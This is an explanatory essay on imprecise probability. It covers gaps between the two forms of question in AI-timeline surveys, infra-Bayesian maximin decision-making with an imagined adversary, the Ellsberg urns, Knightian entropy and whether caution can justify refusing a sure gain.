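The last example starts from an unattributed quotation, probably by Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. The quoted person found that people forecast earlier dates when asked how many years it will take for an event to become 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely than when asked how likely it is within 10, 20 or 50 years. *Some survey results!* (Grace 2017) reports the same pattern. When researchers in a 2016 survey were asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 50 per cent likely, the median answer was 40, but when the question was how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30 per cent.

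The two questions ask about the same curve, the probability over time that AI has arrived. One gives a probability and asks for the year, and the other gives a year and asks for the probability. A person with a single probability distribution would give matching answers, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, found that answers to the two kinds of question differed for every prediction.

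AI Impacts repeated the comparison in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, still relies on that survey as the latest in the series. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains, half of the respondents received questions with fixed probabilities and half received questions with fixed years. The event was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

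| Fixed probability | Median years until then | Fixed number of years | Median probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

One half of the sample reached 50 per cent after 20 years, and the other half after 40. The forecasts are old, but both halves answered the same survey, so the difference between them still needs an explanation.

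*Imprecise Probability I* explains it with Knightian uncertainty, in which a person assigns no single probability to an event. Suppose a respondent has a credal set of possible arrival curves. According to the comment, a question about years elicits the date when at least one curve reaches the stated probability, so the answer follows the upper probability. A question about probabilities elicits the smallest value on any curve, which is the lower probability.

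A respondent might think that the chance of AI arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, is constant and somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, the probability that AI has arrived within $t$ years is $1 - 0.95^t$, which reaches 50 per cent in about 14 years. At 1 per cent a year, the probability of arrival within 14 years is $1 - 0.99^{14}$, or about 13 per cent. The same respondent can therefore answer "14 years" when asked how long until the probability reaches 50 per cent, and "13 per cent" when asked for the probability within 14 years, without changing their mind. A narrower range, from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent a year, reproduces the 2023 median answers of 30 per cent within 20 years and 20 years until 50 per cent.

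Nobody in this example is trying to exploit the respondents. They are not betting, and the researchers gain nothing from a mistaken answer. Even if the explanation is right, the gap measures ignorance about AI progress, not adversariality.

Gietelink Oldenziel rightly warns that this is only a possible explanation. A credal set allows the gap but does not predict its direction. The respondent above could just as well answer 69 years, by which time every curve has reached 50 per cent, and then say that the probability within 14 years may be as high as 51 per cent. The comment does not explain why people would use the fastest curve to answer questions about years and the slowest to answer questions about probabilities.

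A further difficulty is that, according to the same quotation, people asked only about the 10 per cent point answer differently from people asked about 10, 50 and 90 per cent together. The date at which some curve in a credal set reaches 10 per cent does not depend on what else the survey asks, so the difference suggests that respondents partly construct their answers from the questions instead of reading them off a fixed set of curves.

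### Other explanations and a test

Anchoring, the tendency to start from a convenient number and adjust too little, can explain the direction of the gap. People asked for a number of years may start from the present, which makes AI seem close, while people asked for a probability may start from zero, which makes AI seem far away. This explanation doesn't require a credal set. Anchoring could also provide the reason missing from the comment, if people who do have a range of opinions stop at the first answer that seems defensible.

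The questions also differ in their assumptions. Asking when the probability will reach 90 per cent presupposes that it will, and a respondent who doubts this may still give a date. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years and the median was 50, so a few respondents must have resisted the assumption by entering enormous numbers. A respondent who is asked for the probability within 40 years can easily express doubt by answering 5 per cent.

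A reader of Grace's post suggested that people round the current year down to 2000 or 2010. In 2017 this might have made "in 20 years" feel like 2020 or 2030 and so lowered the probability. Such rounding cannot explain much of the 2023 result, where the dates at which the two halves reached 50 per cent were 20 years apart.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence for this bias modest and says that nobody knows which form of question gives more reliable answers.

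An experiment could separate the credal-set account from anchoring by varying people's ignorance while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could ask two groups about the failure of a machine. One group would see long records from the machine's factory, showing that 3 per cent of its working machines fail each year. The other would learn only that the machine came from one of two factories, with yearly failure rates of 1 and 5 per cent. Within each group, a random half would estimate how many years it takes for failure to become 50 per cent likely, and the other half would estimate how likely failure is within 14 years.

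On the credal-set account, the first group has no spread and should give matching answers, about 23 years and 35 per cent, while the second should answer about 14 years and 13 per cent. If anchoring is the cause, both groups should show a gap, since people can adjust too little even when they know the failure rate. If the gap were much larger in the second group, both explanations might be partly right. A survey could check this more directly by asking AI researchers at what prices they would buy and sell a ticket on AI arriving by a given year. If the comment is right, the gap between the two question forms should be largest among the researchers with the widest spreads and disappear among those who name a single price.

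## Knightian uncertainty and the imagined adversary of infra-Bayesianism

Unlike the AI-timelines example, infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, has an adversary. The adversary is imagined and enters through the theory's decision rule.

### The maximin rule as a game

With a single probability distribution, an agent can choose the action with the highest expected reward. With a credal set $C$, each action has a range of expected rewards. The maximin rule looks only at the bottom of each range and chooses the action for which it is highest:

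$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{p \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_p[r(a)],$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward from action $a$.

This formula also describes a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary who sees it picks whichever distribution in $C$ is worst for the agent. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that the mathematics is that of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but that the adversary here only represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities, and is not a real agent or algorithm as it would be in a game.

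This game determines the agent's bid and ask. If $C$ gives A probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the adversary chooses 0.3 when the agent buys a ticket on A and 0.6 when the agent sells one, so the bid is 0.3 and the ask is 0.6. If the adversary had to announce one distribution in advance, the agent would buy and sell at the same price. The spread is how far the adversary can move the probability after seeing which side of the bet the agent took.

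Kosoy's thesis applies the rule to learning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and learns from the results. Usually each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set, and in every round the adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set.

In one of the thesis's examples, the agent sets traffic lights on the roads to a beach and a cinema. The average number of leisure trips residents make is steady, but they switch between the two destinations for reasons that are hard to predict, including the light settings. The agent can learn the average total, and in the theory the adversary chooses how the trips are split.

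The agent's regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N \cdot \max_x \min_{p \in K(x)} \mathbb{E}_p[r] \;-\; \text{expected total reward},$$

where $K(x)$ is the credal set of arm $x$. The first term is $N$ times the value of the game, the most that an agent who knew all the credal sets could guarantee per round. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ for certain classes of problem, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This is a modest standard, because an agent can meet it and still earn much less than the best arm would have paid.

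### Why imagine an adversary

Kosoy's main motive is non-realizability, the situation in which the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Many guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that it is. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how a learner can fail when it wrongly assumes that a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin with a fixed bias. The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, doubling each time. The learner's probability for heads is close to 2/3 after a long run of heads and close to 1/3 after a long run of tails, just before a longer run of the opposite result, and this continues however much data it sees.

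An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, as the traffic model does, so it can be true without being complete. The adversary stands in for whatever the hypothesis omits, which need not be hostile, as the coin sequence shows.

Other agents are nevertheless an important source of non-realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that a learner cannot count on having an exact model of an environment that contains agents as capable as itself. In Gelb's main example, an agent called Omega chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The bettor may answer or decline, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Omega knows the answers and can predict the bettor's replies, so it can choose a question the bettor will get wrong unless they would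 get both right, which happens one time in four. A bettor who always answers therefore averages $0.25 \times 1.1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$.

A Bayesian bettor who thinks their reply has no bearing on the truth will bet anyway, because either yes or no must have a probability of at least 0.5. An infra-Bayesian bettor allows for every way Omega might choose the question, so their probability of being right ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and they decline. Here the adversary is real, and the spread of 0.5 comes entirely from Omega's power to choose.

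### The offset term

Gietelink Oldenziel's comment says that Kosoy's infradistributions generalise credal sets "in a way that I do not fully understand yet". Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the main addition. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it gives a reward $f$ the value

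$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The agent again uses the lowest value that any member gives. An ordinary credal set is the case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. After an observation, the offset records what the agent would have received if something else had happened.

Suppose one coin is fair and a second coin will match it with an unknown probability $q$. An agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads. Before either toss, the ticket is worth $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ whatever $q$ is. After the first toss, it is worth $q$ if the coin landed heads and $1-q$ if it landed tails, and either value could be 0. An agent that updated each distribution separately and then applied the maximin rule would therefore sell the ticket for 0.10 whichever way the first coin landed, even though it had valued the ticket at 0.5 before the toss.

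The offset prevents this. After heads, it adds $0.5(1-q)$, the contribution the ticket would have made after tails. Keeping the ticket is still worth 0.5 for every $q$, while selling it for 0.10 is worth $0.05 + 0.5(1-q)$, which can be as low as 0.05, so the agent keeps it. The agent's price for the ticket now depends partly on what it could have gained if the first coin had landed tails, so an observer can no longer read the agent's opinion of the second coin directly from its bid and ask.

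### Proofs and tests

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the bandit results to a much wider range of problems, including some with many steps in each round. They proved upper and lower bounds on regret, though their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They also note that a learner with low regret does well when the environment is not hostile. If several partial descriptions of the environment are true, the learner's average reward will roughly match or exceed the best guarantee that any of them supports. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard.

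Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on two-armed bandits. In one test, some worlds were safe and others were risky, meaning that the higher-reward arm occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of risk at 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

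In both settings, the infra-Bayesian agent would start with a bid of 0 and an ask of 1 for a ticket on "this world is risky". This spread reflects the agent's refusal to assign a probability and is unrelated to how common the traps are.

### An adversary who sometimes chooses the outcome

The claim that the spread measures adversariality can be made exact. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ an adversary chooses the outcome, and that otherwise it comes from a known distribution $p$. The agent knows nothing about the adversary's choice, so its credal set is

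$$C_\varepsilon = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, q \;:\; q \text{ is any distribution}\}.$$

For any event A that is neither certain nor impossible, the adversary can make A false or make it true. The bid is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)p(A)$, the ask is $(1-\varepsilon)p(A) + \varepsilon$, and the spread is exactly $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| $p(A)$ | Bid | Ask | Spread | Glosten–Milgrom spread, informed share 0.2 |
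|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.920 | 0.200 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.992 | 0.200 | 0.008 |

An informed customer's advantage shrinks as A becomes almost certain, but someone who can make A false can still do just as much damage. The spread therefore measures an adversary's power over outcomes better than it measures the number of informed traders.

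But $C_\varepsilon$ also describes someone who trusts $p$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise has no idea what will happen. On a single yes-no event, every spread fits the model. A bid of 0.3 and an ask of 0.6 correspond to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $p(A) = 0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, whatever the real reason for the two prices.

With three or more outcomes, we can partly test for this kind of adversary, because it would make the bids on the separate outcomes add up to $1-\varepsilon$. Wheeler's soup can fails the test because each of its three outcomes has a spread of 0.35, but the bids add up to 0.55 instead of 0.65. Failing the test rules out such an adversary, but passing it would not show that one exists.

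### The Ellsberg urns

The best-known spread without an obvious opponent comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. People typically value a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red the same as one that pays if it is black, but they value both less than the same bet on either colour from the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because if red from the second urn has a probability below 0.5, black must have a probability above 0.5.

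A credal set explains the preference for the first urn. In Kosoy's treatment, the probability of red from the second urn might range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet on that urn is then worth $30 to a maximin agent, and each bet on the first is worth $50. The spread on red is 0.4, even though the urn is not an adversary.

Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, argues that these choices are no paradox if the subject gives some positive probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers. Suppose the subject thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the experimenter will rig the second urn against whichever colour the subject bets on. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $40. This subject uses ordinary expected values and has no credal set, yet behaves just like an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

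Morris accepts part of this. If someone offers only a bet on red from the second urn, the offer suggests that the urn contains few red balls. But Ellsberg's subjects can choose from all four bets, so they can infer nothing about the mixture from the offer. Morris suggests that they are misapplying a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where people who ask for a price at which someone will bet either way often intend to exploit the answer. The experimenter could still rig the urn after hearing the choice, so offering all four bets only partly answers Kadane.

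On the opposing view, ambiguity matters even when nobody is offering a bet. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) illustrates this view before rejecting it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and giving a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest. Peter Walley regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision, which would make fear of being cheated at most a secondary cause of the spread.

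Morris proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. If hidden information can explain each of a person's cautious choices, but only by supposing that the other side knows something different each time, then the person really does dislike uncertainty. Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* reports a more direct test, an experiment that removed the better-informed party but kept the ambiguity. Subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. This supports Kadane and Morris, and suggests that much of the Ellsberg spread is a response to a suspected adversary. But removing the suspicion should have left subjects indifferent between the urns, so their preference for the ambiguous bet needs further explanation.

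### Opponents who produce no spread

An opponent whose behaviour is known produces no spread, however hostile it is. Suppose the bettor knows that Omega always asks a question they will get wrong if there is one. The probability of being right is then exactly 0.25, so the bid and the ask are both 0.25. This is the most hostile Omega possible, yet the spread has fallen from 0.5 to 0, and the hostility now affects only the price.

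Randomising can also remove a spread. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Consider a ticket on a match. If the player who wants a match shows heads with probability $x$, and knows nothing about the opponent's choice, the probability of a match lies between $x$ and $1-x$:

| Chance of showing heads | Bid on a match | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
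| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The opponent is the same in every row. The player can toss a fair coin to win with probability exactly 0.5, provided the opponent cannot see or predict the toss. The minimax theorem generalises this to any finite zero-sum game. A player who may randomise can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's strategy as they could get by responding to the opponent's best announced strategy.

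A spread of 0 is correct if "adversariality" means exposure to harm, because an opponent can't use their choice against a player who tosses a fair coin. If it means how hostile the opponent is, the spread is wrong in at least two of the three rows. Tossing a coin also works on Ellsberg's second urn if its contents are already fixed. A subject who decides between red and black this way wins half the time whatever the mixture, so a maximin agent who is allowed to do this values the choice of colour at $50.

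### Knightian entropy

Kosoy has suggested Knightian entropy as another measure of the freedom that a credal set leaves. If someone sends messages by choosing distributions from the set, and the receiver sees only the outcomes, the Knightian entropy is the most information, on average, that one outcome can convey about the message. It is 0 if the set contains a single distribution, and $\ln n$ if it contains every distribution over $n$ outcomes. For a coin of wholly unknown bias, it is $\ln 2$, or one bit.

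Knightian entropy gives one number for the whole credal set instead of a separate spread for each ticket. It can also differ between events with the same spread. If the probability of A runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the spread is 0.2 and the Knightian entropy is about 0.03 bits. If it runs from 0 to 0.2, the spread is the same but the Knightian entropy is about 0.11 bits, because A can then happen only if the sender has chosen to allow it. Like the spread, Knightian entropy measures what someone could do with the freedom to choose from the credal set. It does not show whether anyone is there to choose, since the coin of unknown bias has a Knightian entropy of one bit even though it has no sender.

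### Could fear of an adversary justify refusing a sure gain?

Elga describes an agent that is offered two bets on an event H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, while Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees $5, but an agent that assigns H the probability interval [0.1, 0.8] may refuse both. Elga specifies that the agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and that its opinion of H will not change between the offers.

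Some defenders of imprecise probability accept that an agent may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same distribution in both decisions, and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote of such caution that "cowards may be rational". Others look for a rule that forbids refusing both. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but Elga replies that this brings back the exactness that the range was meant to avoid. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts Bet B. Elga objects that putting on a raincoat could then make someone more confident of rain. The agent could also plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, or treat the two refusals as irrational only in combination. Elga answers that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently because of a bet they have already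 declined.

Elga lists the maximin rule among those that permit both refusals. That is true if the agent judges each bet separately, but not if it compares whole plans, as infra-Bayesian agents do:

| Plan | Worst expected result |
|---|---|
| Accept both | +$5.00 |
| Refuse both | $0 |
| Accept only A | −$5.00 |
| Accept only B | −$7.50 |

The agent accepts both bets. Once it holds Bet A, it has no reason to refuse Bet B, which turns a possible loss into a certain gain.

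In Elga's case, Bets A and B together pay $5 whether or not H is true, so fear of an adversary cannot justify refusing both, even if the adversary controls H. Such fear can justify refusal if Bet B might not be offered. Suppose the person making the offers knows whether H is true, and may withdraw Bet B when Bet A is about to lose. If the withdrawal succeeds with probability $w$, accepting Bet A and hoping for Bet B has a worst-case expected payoff of $5 - 12w$ dollars, so the agent should refuse Bet A once $w$ exceeds about 0.42. Gelb's Omega example is similar in that a bet on yes and a bet on no would together pay 0.1 for certain, but the bettor may take only one of them.

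Caution can worsen performance when there is no adversary. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which players see four new tosses of a coin of unknown bias before each of 1,000 games, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. The odds are random, so no opponent can choose terms that exploit the player's ignorance. A Bayesian player who started by treating every bias as equally likely did better than the players tested that used imprecise probabilities.
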